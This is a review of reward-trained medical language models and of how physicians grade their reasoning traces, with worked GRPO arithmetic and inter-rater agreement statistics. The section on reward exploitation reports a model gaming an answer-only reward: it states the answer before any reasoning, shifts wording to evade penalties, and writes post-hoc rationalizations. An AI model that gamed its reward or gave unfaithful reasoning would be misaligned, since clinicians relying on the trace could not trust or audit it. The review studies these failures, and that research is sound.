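# Clinician assessment of reasoning traces from reward-trained medical models

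## How answer-only rewards train a medical model to reason

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. In a medical model, the trace usually resembles a clinician's working. It lists the findings in a case, compares possible diagnoses or treatments and ends with a choice. Developers often cite the trace as a reason to trust the model, because a doctor can read and check it. A few studies test that idea by having physicians grade traces for false statements, skipped steps and justifications made up after the fact.

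Many medical models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question, a program or a second model compares the final answer with a known solution, and the result serves as the training signal. This signal is called an answer-only reward, or outcome reward. It ignores everything before the answer, which is why clinicians' grading of the reasoning matters. A process reward scores the reasoning steps, with or without the answer. Whether answer-only rewards can produce reasoning that a supervising clinician could trust or audit depends first on what happens in a single training step.

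### One training step

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from MedQA, a bank of US medical licensing exam questions that many developers train on. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The question asks for the best treatment and offers five antibiotics and "none of the above". The answer key lists nitrofurantoin.

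A common algorithm for training on such a question is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model first samples several responses to the same question, each with its own trace and its own letter. A program extracts each letter and compares it with the key, giving a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how that response did against the rest of its group:

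A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the update adjusts the model's weights to make tokens (words or word fragments) more probable if they came from responses with a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage was negative. A clipping rule limits how much one step can change the model.

Suppose the model samples eight responses. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same number to train a medical model called AlphaMed. Five responses give nitrofurantoin, the correct drug, and three give a wrong one. Three of the five correct responses have sound reasoning, meaning that their medical claims are true and their steps justify the conclusion, and two do not. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484.

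| Responses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, sound reasoning | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 correct, unsound reasoning | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −1.29 |

The two unsound responses are reinforced exactly as much as the three sound ones. Under an answer-only reward, GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token within a response, so a false sentence in a correct response becomes more probable along with the true sentence beside it. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes step-level supervision to address this weakness.

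If all eight responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so any unsound traces among the eight stay as likely as before. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65, more than three times the figure in the table. A smaller spread of rewards produces a larger advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. On a hard question, the lone correct response gets the same +2.65 whether it came from excellent reasoning or a lucky guess.

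### How much pressure there is towards sound reasoning

Over many questions, rewarding only answers does favour sound reasoning, as long as unsound reasoning gets more answers wrong. In the example above, the three wrong responses presumably rest on unsound reasoning too. Counting them, the five unsound responses have an average advantage of −0.46, against +0.77 for the three sound ones. Some developers go further and treat rewarding correct answers as the same as rewarding correct reasoning. According to *MedVLThinker* (2025), a study of medical models that also take images, RLVR "directly incentivizes correct reasoning by rewarding only the final outcome". "Directly" is wrong here, because the two unsound responses with correct answers get the same advantage as the sound ones.

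The argument depends on that condition. Suppose the model learns a shortcut, such as associating a phrase in the question with the name of a drug, and the shortcut leads to the right option about as often as careful reasoning does. Both then earn about the same average reward, so training does not reinforce careful reasoning over the shortcut. The dispute is therefore about an empirical question, which is how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer in medicine.

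Multiple-choice exams make it easy to reach the right answer without sound reasoning. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and eight blind guesses will include at least one right answer on about 90% of questions. Blind guessing almost never works on a mathematics problem whose answer is an arbitrary number. Blind guessing mostly adds noise to training, because the misses lower the probability of guessing about as much as the hits raise it. Pattern recognition is the bigger worry, since it beats chance. Anyone who has done a few hundred practice questions will connect "pregnant" and "burning on urination" with nitrofurantoin without reasoning about the kidneys. Many other questions require only recall, so a reasoning trace can contribute little to the answer. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) cites an analysis that classes 68.2% of MedMCQA, a large set of Indian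 medical entrance-exam questions, as factual recall.

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) rebuilt their data to address this problem. They started with 192,000 exam questions and removed those that three small models all answered correctly, along with short questions and those with ambiguous answers. GPT-4o then rewrote the rest without options, leaving about 40,000 questions. Without options, a model no longer has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, but it may still recognise a familiar vignette.

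Mathematics also has the advantage that a program or an annotator can often check its intermediate steps. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ClinicalGPT-R1* that real diagnostic work often lacks such steps. Reasoning traces also seem to differ between the fields. When DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model mainly on mathematics, coding and logic in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Zhang and colleagues saw much shorter reasoning and no self-checking in their medical model, and they suspected that multiple-choice questions require less reasoning. Their model was also much smaller (3 billion parameters against 671 billion), so the subject matter may not fully explain the difference.

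### The main models and their rewards

The models that recur in this literature differ in how developers trained them before reinforcement learning and in the details of the reward. Some developers first fine-tune the model to imitate written traces. Some use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from any point in a response.

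| Model | Traces to imitate first | Algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | GRPO | Correct answer and correct format, equally weighted |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 20,000, built with GPT-4o | PPO | 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong, 0 if the response skips the reasoning |
| ClinicalGPT-R1 | Synthetic traces, partly from patient records | PPO | Same as HuatuoGPT-o1 |
| Med-RLVR | None | PPO | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, −1 for a bad format |
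| AlphaMed | None | GRPO | 1 for the correct boxed letter, 0 otherwise |
| Gazal-R1 | About 140,000 | GRPO | Correct answer, format, length, a penalty for repetition |

Much of the medical work is modeled on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a general model. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the content of its reasoning unconstrained. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a less pure example of answer-only training. The company fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational traces, added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and used models of human preference to score answers to general requests. Physicians who grade DeepSeek-R1 traces are therefore grading the product of several rewards, none of them specifically medical.

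HuatuoGPT-o1 and ClinicalGPT-R1 were each trained on worked reasoning before any reinforcement learning, but the reference answer also determined which reasoning they saw. For HuatuoGPT-o1, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt a problem and, if a checker rejected the answer, try again with a new approach, a correction or backtracking. Once the answer was right, they had GPT-4o rewrite the whole search as one continuous narrative. The process did not require anyone to confirm that the reasoning was medically true. Lan and colleagues went further with ClinicalGPT-R1. When every attempt failed, they put the reference answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning towards it. Such a trace is a post-hoc rationalization, a justification for an answer already settled by other means, and it went into the training data as an example to follow.

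HuatuoGPT-o1 gives free-text answers, and the same disease can have several names, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the reference. They checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found that 96.5% were right in the fine-tuning stage and 94.5% in the reinforcement stage, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for simple text matching. These figures cover only the judging of answers, since GPT-4o did not assess the reasoning.

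AlphaMed is the cleanest test of answer-only training in medicine. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters without written reasoning traces and rewarded only the correct answer letter. In a pilot with 1,200 questions per run, accuracy on MedQA rose by as much as 15.5 percentage points over the original model. The models still produced step-by-step reasoning, which Liu and colleagues describe as "offering valuable interpretability into the model's decision-making". The accuracy gains cannot support that claim, because a response with the correct letter would earn the same reward even if its steps were false or played no part in the choice.

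### Reward exploitation during training

Zhang and colleagues saw their model exploit the reward. They trained Med-RLVR from a small base model on 10,178 MedQA questions and sorted its output during training into six stages. In the first three stages, the model ignored the required layout, then followed it wordily, then followed it concisely. In the fourth, which they call "Direct Answer Hacker", the reasoning became shorter and the model began it by stating the correct letter before explaining it. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that follows the letter cannot have produced it. In the fifth stage, the reasoning moved outside the section set aside for it. In the last stage it moved back, though some examples still showed the exploit.

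Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model shifted to other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. Penalising wrong answers made the exploit more common. A 7-billion-parameter model showed similar patterns. They had not seen reports of this behaviour in mathematics or coding, and suggested that printed answer options may be the cause because they narrow the model's search space. The paper shows that the exploit occurs, but gives no frequency for any stage, so its prevalence is unknown.

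One of their final-stage examples concerns a 65-year-old man with acute chest pain. The trace gives his acute coronary syndrome and left ventricular ejection fraction of 58% as reasons for antiplatelet treatment, then picks clopidogrel, a standard partner to aspirin in that condition. An ejection fraction of 58% is normal and is no reason to give an antiplatelet drug, but checking only the answer letter would not reveal this error.

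Adly and colleagues, who developed the 32-billion-parameter medical model Gazal-R1, describe the same weakness in their report on it. They call it "false positive verification", meaning that the check accepts a response as correct although the reasoning behind it was flawed or nonsensical. They argue that complex medical problems in multiple-choice form often have guessable answers, and that a rule that checks only the letter gives the same reward however the model reached it. Because Gazal-R1 practised only on multiple-choice questions, they say, it could have learned to give correct answers without the clinical logic. Their argument is plausible, and they watched the training, but they did not measure how often this happened. Their discussion cites a figure of "up to 51%" for wrongly validated responses, but that figure comes from another group's work and is not a rate for Gazal-R1.

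They also partly blame GRPO, contrasting it with PPO paired with a reward model that scores the reasoning. But this is a contrast between rewards. PPO can credit different parts of a response differently, but under an answer-only reward the second network predicts only whether the answer will be right, so a false step that makes the correct letter more likely still earns credit. GRPO also works with process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version in which a process reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. That version beat the answer-only one on two mathematics benchmarks.

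Developers still have a reason to avoid process rewards. DeepSeek-AI found that models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training, so it used none to score answers or steps in R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. A fixed rule that checks the answer letter is crude, but it is hard to trick into accepting a wrong letter. Several groups have since changed the reward in medical training to include the reasoning.

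### Four properties of a response

"Good reasoning" can mean several things, and the pregnant woman with burning on urination is enough to separate them.

An answer-only reward depends only on whether the response picks nitrofurantoin, the correct answer. A random guess among the six options is correct one time in six.

A trace is factually accurate if every claim in it is medically true and fits the case. Suppose a trace recommends nitrofurantoin because the drug "reaches high levels in kidney tissue and would also cover a kidney infection". The answer is right, but the stated reason is false, because the drug concentrates in the urine and reaches poor levels in kidney tissue. A clinician who believed the trace could undertreat a later patient who has a kidney infection.

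A trace can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true and it ends at the right drug. For example, it might include the facts that burning on urination suggests a bladder infection, that nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections and that doctors use it in the second trimester, but leave out that the patient has no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The conclusion needs that step because those findings argue against a kidney infection and so make nitrofurantoin an adequate choice.

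A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Imagine one that names the drug, rules out kidney infection from the examination and explains why ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are poor choices in pregnancy. A physician would find nothing to correct. Yet the model may have settled on nitrofurantoin from the words "pregnant" and "burning" alone, and would have chosen it just the same for a woman with a high fever and flank pain. Faithfulness can also survive where accuracy fails: if the model really did rely on the false belief about kidney tissue, a trace that reports the belief is faithful, and it is more use to an auditor than a polished one that hides it. (Some medical papers write "faithful" when they mean factually accurate.)

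A physician who has the case can judge a reasoning trace's accuracy and completeness by reading it, but testing its faithfulness requires changing the question or the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

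## How physicians grade a reasoning trace

A doctor who grades a trace has the case, the trace and a form to fill in. Some forms have one score for the whole trace and others have a box for every sentence, so a trace that does well on one form can fail on another.

### Scores for the whole trace

The quickest method is to read the text and score it on a few scales, usually from 1 to 5. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians scored the replies of three commercial chatbots to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The scales covered logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, the urgency of the advice and potential harm. The physicians also marked whether each reply contained invented facts.

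Doctors interpret the same number differently, so some forms describe each score in words. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a form to test a diagnostic system. In that system, copies of a language model play different specialists, debate a diagnosis and check how it changes when they alter a finding in the case. A trace earned 1 for logical coherence if it had no clear chain from evidence to conclusion. It earned 5 for its differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that might explain the findings) if it gave at least two alternatives with clear reasoning for each.

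A single score for a whole trace doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a trace about the pregnant woman with burning on urination has eleven correct sentences and one false one, which claims that nitrofurantoin reaches high levels in kidney tissue. One doctor might give it 4 for accuracy because nearly all of it is right, while another might give it 2 because the false sentence could hurt a later patient. Averaging scores over many traces makes such errors even harder to find.

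### The R-IDEA score

Schaye, Miller and colleagues designed R-IDEA, a four-item revision of an older tool called IDEA, to give trainee doctors feedback on their hospital admission notes (*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, 2021). Researchers have since applied it to language models.

| Item | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (I) | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and precise medical terms such as "volume overload" |
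| Differential diagnosis (D) | 0–2 | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, 2 if both are explicit |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis (E) | 0–2 | 1 for one objective data point, 2 for two or more |
| Alternative diagnoses explained (A) | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

The total runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as high-quality documentation. Of 252 trainee notes, 53% met that threshold. Three physicians scored 50 of the notes with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, meaning that about 84% of the variation in scores came from differences between notes and the rest from the raters and noise. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, probably in large part because the raters mostly count things.

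The score's reliance on counting is also its weakness. The panel did not have the patients' full charts, so it rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. Schaye and colleagues intended supervisors to assess both in practice. Anyone who uses the score for a language model has to add a separate accuracy check.

The cut-off is also easier for a model to reach than for a tired trainee. A trace gets 4 points for restating the case well and 2 more for an explicit, ranked list of diagnoses, so it can score 6, which counts as "high-quality", without explaining any of them. The trainees did well on the summary, averaging 3.37 out of 4, but poorly on explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2. A trace about the pregnant woman could even earn all ten points for diagnosing a bladder infection and then recommend nitrofurantoin because of the false claim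 about kidney tissue, since no item covers that recommendation or the reason for it.

### Labels for each step

To find where the errors in a trace are, a grader can label each step separately. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, with 40 real cases from paediatric urology. A small general-purpose reasoning model recommended the next clinical step for each patient and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers split the reasoning at punctuation marks into 305 segments, and two physicians labelled each segment as correct, incorrect, hedging or partially true.

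Most analyses need two classes, so the middle labels have to go into one of them. Kohli and colleagues grouped hedging and partly true segments with the incorrect ones because they wanted to identify segments that a clinician could trust without review, and a half-true statement can still mislead. Their reported detection rates fit a split of 160 accepted segments and 145 flagged ones, so the physicians seem to have accepted only about half of the segments. The flagged segments were not necessarily false. A sentence such as "the pain may come from the varicocele, but this is uncertain" may be the most honest one in the trace, but this rule counts it as a problem. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, list well-calibrated uncertainty as part of good clinical reasoning.

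Graders also need a rule for errors that carry into later steps. Suppose step 3 of a trace includes a made-up fever, step 4 infers a kidney infection from it, and step 5 picks an intravenous drug. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) has graders judge each step on its own claims, so a later step is wrong only if it repeats the false claim or adds another. Kohli and colleagues instructed automated graders of mathematics to also mark as wrong any step that builds on an earlier error. Under that rule, steps 4 and 5 would be wrong too, and the error rate could triple for the same trace.

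Omissions are harder to grade because there is no sentence to label. In one of the urology cases, the patient had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The trace used real facts from the case but moved towards reassurance and no further imaging. The physician thought the next step should include checks on urination, possible surgery to widen the opening, and follow-up imaging. The omission led to a bad recommendation, which the physician could flag. If the model had left out the same considerations but still made the right recommendation, the physician might have passed every sentence. Step labels are therefore worst at catching omissions when the trace's answer is correct, unless the form has a separate item for missing steps.

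### Comparison with a physician's own explanation

A physician can help catch omissions by writing down beforehand what a good explanation needs to contain. Jiang and colleagues describe two test sets that take a similar approach. MedThink-Bench has 500 difficult questions with step-by-step expert rationales, and graders check how many of the expert's points appear in the model's reasoning. MedR-Bench has 1,453 patient cases with reference reasoning that its developers derived from published case reports.

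A reference explanation helps graders spot missing steps, but it also makes one approach the standard. Two good doctors can treat the same patient differently, so a sound trace loses points if it follows a different approach from the reference. Graders can also score a trace too high if they only check whether the expert's points appear, because an extra false sentence then doesn't lower the score.

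Points also differ in importance. Jiang and colleagues report on five clinician-written scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. An unweighted count would have made the models look much better than a physician would judge them.

### Choices that change the result

Studies with the same form can reach different results because they differ in who grades and what the graders know. For *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, a GPT model proposed the step labels and two graduate students checked them. A careful student can notice that a trace contradicts the case, but is less likely than a specialist to notice that a confident claim about a drug is wrong. The graders in the urology study were a paediatric urologist with more than 25 years of experience and a junior colleague from the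 same clinic, so they had more expertise but a narrow range of opinion. The two physicians who graded traces for You and colleagues are co-authors of the paper, so they had some stake in the result. The main protection against bias was hiding which method had produced each trace.

This kind of blinding is less effective when the traces look different. The physicians found that ordinary prompting produced verbose, repetitive traces, while the new system's were more concise and structured, so they may have been able to guess which method produced each one.

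It is harder to decide whether graders should see the correct answer. You and colleagues displayed the true diagnosis beside the two predictions. A grader who knows the diagnosis can quickly see where a trace goes wrong, but may also be too lenient with a weak trace that reaches the right answer.

Without the answer, though, the trace itself can persuade the grader. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked three doctors whether diagnoses from Russian health records were plausible given the patients' complaints. The doctors saw each diagnosis first with an explanation by GPT-3.5 and later without one. One doctor accepted 48 diagnoses only with the explanation and 7 only without it. For the other two, the figures were 38 against 11 and 39 against 17. The explanations added no information about the patient, so the text alone seems to have made the diagnoses more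 convincing, although the fixed order may have contributed.

When models check their own work, graders must also decide how to score a mistake that the trace later corrects. For example, a trace might call ciprofloxacin safe in pregnancy, then say "wait, doctors usually avoid it in pregnancy", and settle on nitrofurantoin. A grader who labels each step on its own would mark an error, while one who looks only at the claims supporting the conclusion would not. This matters for reward-trained models in particular, because backtracking is common in some of their traces and Chen and colleagues deliberately included it in the training examples for HuatuoGPT-o1.

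An open correction is a minor problem for a supervising clinician, who can see both the mistake and the repair, but a silent correction is worse. If the model writes that ciprofloxacin is safe and later rejects it as unsafe without revisiting the earlier statement, the conclusion is right but does not follow from the trace. Afolabi and colleagues gave silent corrections a separate yes-or-no item. If a study reports only that a trace "contains an error", readers can't tell whether the error was corrected openly or silently.

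### The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning

The most useful number for judging answer-only rewards is the share of correct answers whose trace is unsound:

U = correct answers with an unsound trace / all correct answers

In the earlier example, five of the eight sampled responses had the correct drug, and two of those five had unsound reasoning, so U is 2/5, or 40%. Across all eight traces, the share with unsound reasoning is 5/8, or 62.5%. Studies often report this overall share, but it is a poor guide to U because it includes wrong answers, which usually come with bad reasoning and which a clinician may catch for other reasons. U covers only correct answers, where checking the answer gives no warning of unsound reasoning.

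To estimate U, a study has to sample correct answers and report them separately. You et al. chose 12 pairs of traces, half in which both methods were right and half in which both were wrong. This is a fair way to compare two methods, but the finding that 37.5% of judgements identified factual errors in the new system's traces pools the two halves, so it does not estimate U. The graded traces also came from a general model and a medical model fine-tuned on worked examples, neither of which is a case of answer-only training in medicine. For *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, the students reviewed every trace with a wrong answer but only a sample of 100 questions with correct ones, so they were more likely to miss errors behind correct answers.

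U also depends on the unit of grading. Suppose each step has a probability p of containing an error, a trace has n steps, and errors occur independently. The probability that a trace contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 3% and n = 12, this is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. One paper could report that 97% of reasoning steps are correct while another reports, for the same traces, that nearly a third contain an error. At the same 3% per step, a 4-step trace has an 11% chance of containing an error and a 30-step trace has a 60% chance, so a model that writes more will look worse on a per-trace count even if each step is just as reliable.

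Real errors are not independent, which usually lowers the per-trace figure. In 100 traces of 12 steps, a 3% rate means 36 bad steps. If an invented test result typically appears in three steps of the same trace, those bad steps come from at most 12 traces, or 12% rather than the 31% expected if errors were independent. Converting a per-step rate into U therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

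The grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A physician who wrongly flags 2% of good steps will find an "error" in about 22% of sound 12-step traces. Knowing whether a second physician would have flagged the same steps helps readers decide whether to accept a value of U.

### How far physicians agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same label. It can be misleading, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

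κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for less than chance. A real case comes from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, a test set for automated graders, for which physicians labelled 5,763 steps of reasoning with planted errors. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, and kappa was 0.69. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

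(0.847 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.51

Two physicians flagging steps at random, each at their usual rate, would agree on about 51% of them. The actual physicians' agreement was 34 percentage points higher, which is 69% of the 49-point maximum possible improvement over chance.

Errors are much rarer in ordinary traces than in deliberately corrupted ones, so the same percentage agreement gives a lower kappa. If two doctors each flag 3% of steps and agree on 97% of all steps, kappa is only 0.48, because they would agree on about 94% by chance. In 1,000 steps, each doctor would flag 30, but only 15 of those would be the same.

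*Deciphering Diagnoses* shows how much doctors can disagree about whether an explanation contains an error. The paper is old for this field, and GPT-3.5 is not a reasoning model, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Its findings about doctors are probably more relevant. Umerenkov and colleagues kept the 388 cases in which all three doctors accepted the recorded diagnosis, which comes close to grading correct answers only. Two or more of the doctors flagged an error in 20 explanations (5%), and at least one did in 115 (30%). Individually, the doctors flagged about 20%, 7% and 9%.

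If the three doctors had flagged explanations independently at those rates, two or more would have flagged the same one by chance about 13 or 14 times. They did so 20 times. A three-rater version of kappa, calculated from the same counts, is below 0.1, although any two of the doctors gave the same verdict about 81% of the time.

When Umerenkov and colleagues looked at the cases in detail, they found that errors marked by only one doctor were often valid concerns that the other two had missed. They concluded that the true error rate lay between 5% and 30%. A majority vote works well when raters make random mistakes in both directions, but here the doctors seem mainly to have overlooked errors, so a majority vote discards real ones.

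Two other results from the study support the same conclusion. The doctors graded 131 cases again more than a month later, and each gave the same verdict as before on whether the explanation contained errors in 72%, 82% and 92% of them. GPT-3.5 had written new explanations in the meantime, so some of the changes may be legitimate. One author, who had seven years of medical experience, also reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged and found invented symptoms in 24, while the doctors' comments mentioned them in 12. Graders can spot an invented symptom without special expertise by comparing the explanation with the patient's list of complaints. The paper attributes the gap to the author's closer reading and knowledge of the mistakes language models tend to make, which suggests that training graders could help.

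More recent work does not show that the problem has gone away. In their study of debating specialists, You and colleagues had two physicians rate 12 traces from ordinary prompting and 12 from the new system, and published the physicians' agreement on each item. These figures measure whether the two physicians gave a trace the same rating, not how good the trace was.

| Item | Kappa, ordinary prompting | Kappa, new system |
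|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Invented findings | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Logical coherence | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Efficiency | 0.08 | −0.39 |
| Explanation of final diagnosis | 0.42 | −0.06 |

The first three items are yes-or-no questions. The others use scales from 1 to 5, and their kappa is weighted to give partial credit for ratings that are close. With 12 traces, a single changed mark moves the raw agreement by 8 percentage points, so the exact values deserve little weight. Another item, serious harm, has a kappa of zero even though the physicians agreed on 10 of the 12 traces, which happens when one rater never ticks the box and the other ticks it twice.

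The physicians agreed fairly well on whether a trace contained something false or invented, since they could point to a sentence and check it. They agreed poorly on whether it was complete, which depends on what each doctor thinks the case requires. You et al. report that the new system's traces were complete in 79.2% of judgements and more often complete than those from ordinary prompting, but this result is hard to rely on because the kappa for completeness was −0.15.

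### Why reading cannot establish faithfulness

Despite this disagreement, accuracy and completeness are at least qualities a reader can judge. A physician needs only the trace and their medical training, and two doctors who disagree can argue about it and look things up.

Physicians cannot judge faithfulness by reading a trace, because they see only the text and not the process that produced the answer. Even an expert could not tell a trace that led to the answer from an identical one written to fit it. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their review to "expressed" clinical reasoning and treat faithfulness as a separate question. Afolabi and colleagues use the term more loosely, describing their physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness although the scales cover properties of the text, such as accuracy and consistency. They tested faithfulness itself in other experiments, by changing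 the prompt and checking whether the answer changed.

A reader may suspect rationalization when a trace gives the answer before the reasons, as some Med-RLVR traces did, when it invents a finding that supports the chosen option, or when its reasons fit a rejected option just as well. But a model can also make these mistakes while actually reasoning towards an answer, and a trace without them may still be a rationalization. A correct answer is not reassuring either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers from clinical models often had lower faithfulness than incorrect ones.

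In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the diagnosis in the prompt and asked it to explain why the complaints matched, so every explanation was a post-hoc rationalization. The doctors did not know where the 388 explanations came from, and they found no errors in 80% to 93% of them, depending on the doctor.

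## Physician ratings and error reviews of reasoning models

Clinicians have mostly assessed reasoning models either by rating whole outputs on a scale or by reviewing a model's wrong answers to find where the reasoning failed. Most of the models are general ones, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3, rather than medical models trained on exam answers. Developers have since released much stronger systems, so the accuracy figures are dated, but the problems with the grading still apply.

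### Ratings of whole outputs

Three rating studies differ widely in who graded and what the graders read. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had internists score o1-preview, an early version of o1, on teaching cases. *Science* published the study, first released as a preprint, in 2026. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Above Its Weight*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with o1 on pancreatic cancer. Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026), in *Intelligence without intuition*, ran a pilot on low-back pain with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

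| | Brodeur and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Knauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 virtual patients, four stages each | 20 questions from treatment guidelines | 5 published cases, three tasks each |
| Graders of the reasoning | 2 internists | 2 physicians with expertise in generative AI | 5 physiotherapists |
| Blinding | None described | To the model, the question and the answer | None described |
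| Text graded | Justification written on request | Raw trace for DeepSeek-R1, filtered summary for o1 | Step-by-step summary written on request |
| Scale | R-IDEA, 0–10 | Logical coherence and error handling, 1–5 | Conceptual reasoning and four other qualities, 0–10 |
| Result | 78 of 80 responses with full marks | Median 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 for o1 on both scales | Medians of 8 or 9 for every model |
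| Agreement | Kappa 0.89 | Kappa 0.62 | Intraclass correlation 0.12 |

The 78 perfect scores for o1-preview come from the preprint. On the same cases, an earlier study had found perfect R-IDEA scores for 47 of 80 responses from GPT-4, 28 of 80 from attending physicians and 16 of 80 from residents. OpenAI hides the raw trace, so the internists graded text that o1-preview wrote for the reader. The prompt requested a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which are close to what R-IDEA measures. GPT-4 did worse with a similar prompt, so the prompt cannot fully explain o1-preview's scores. Because nearly all of o1-preview's responses got full marks, R-IDEA cannot separate the good reasoning from the excellent reasoning among them.

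Brodeur and colleagues also used a measure on which full marks were harder to get. For 18 of the cases, they calculated the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that the model listed at the first stage. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider even when they are unlikely. The median was 92%, but in about a quarter of the cases the model listed 62% or less. Although its documentation scores were nearly perfect, the model did not do significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians on this measure.

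Li and colleagues blinded their graders more strictly than most. Two pancreatic surgeons graded the answers. Two other physicians graded the reasoning without seeing the question or the answer, so a correct answer could not make them lenient. These two could judge whether a trace was coherent, but they had little basis for judging whether it omitted something the question required.

Their counts suggest that such a score can track the answer only loosely. DeepSeek-R1 got full marks on both scales for 15 of its 20 traces, but only 14 of its answers were completely correct, so at least one top-rated trace came with a flawed answer. o1 also had 14 completely correct answers, but only one of its summaries got full marks on both scales, so the graders marked down the reasoning for at least 13 correct answers. o1's actual reasoning in those cases may still have been sound, because the graders saw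 only summaries written by a second model. Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason for o1's lower scores. They also point out that DeepSeek trained its model on examples filtered for readability. If they are right, part of the one-point gap is a difference in presentation.

One question DeepSeek-R1 got wrong was whether to repeat a chemotherapy regimen after the cancer returns. Under the guidelines, the answer depends on whether metastases appeared within six months of the end of treatment. DeepSeek-R1 noted that a later recurrence might mean the cancer still responds to the original drugs, but advised against repeating them. A grader who did not know the guidelines could easily mistake this advice for a sensible qualification.

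In the low-back-pain study, the graders were physiotherapists rather than physicians, and their ratings barely agreed. The intraclass correlation was 0.12 for the average of all five ratings, which should be steadier than any one of them, and this implies about 0.03 for a single rater. For conceptual reasoning, the main outcome, the correlation was zero, and a fifth of the ratings were missing. Agreement may have been low because the raters had different ideas of good reasoning or because the outputs differed little. Knauer and colleagues favour the first explanation and point to a lack of consensus about how to manage low-back pain. The median ratings were 8 or 9 out of 10, but in written comments the same raters criticised the models' logical coherence, attention to the individual patient and lack of intuition.

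None of these studies includes a medical model trained by reinforcement learning, but Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) built and tested one for psychiatry in *MentalSeek-Dx*, which shares the model's name. Its reward covers the intermediate diagnostic stages as well as the final diagnosis. Twelve medical experts, blinded to the source, rated its reasoning above that of three general models for logical rigour, evidence, completeness and consideration of alternatives. The published counts add up to 12 for each model and quality, so each expert seems to have given each model one overall score per quality. Such scores reflect an impression of a model's style of reasoning and cannot show how many individual traces contain errors.

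### High scores on incomplete evidence

A trace can score well on a reasoning form and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases. In each of three rounds, the models had to request test results one at a time before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

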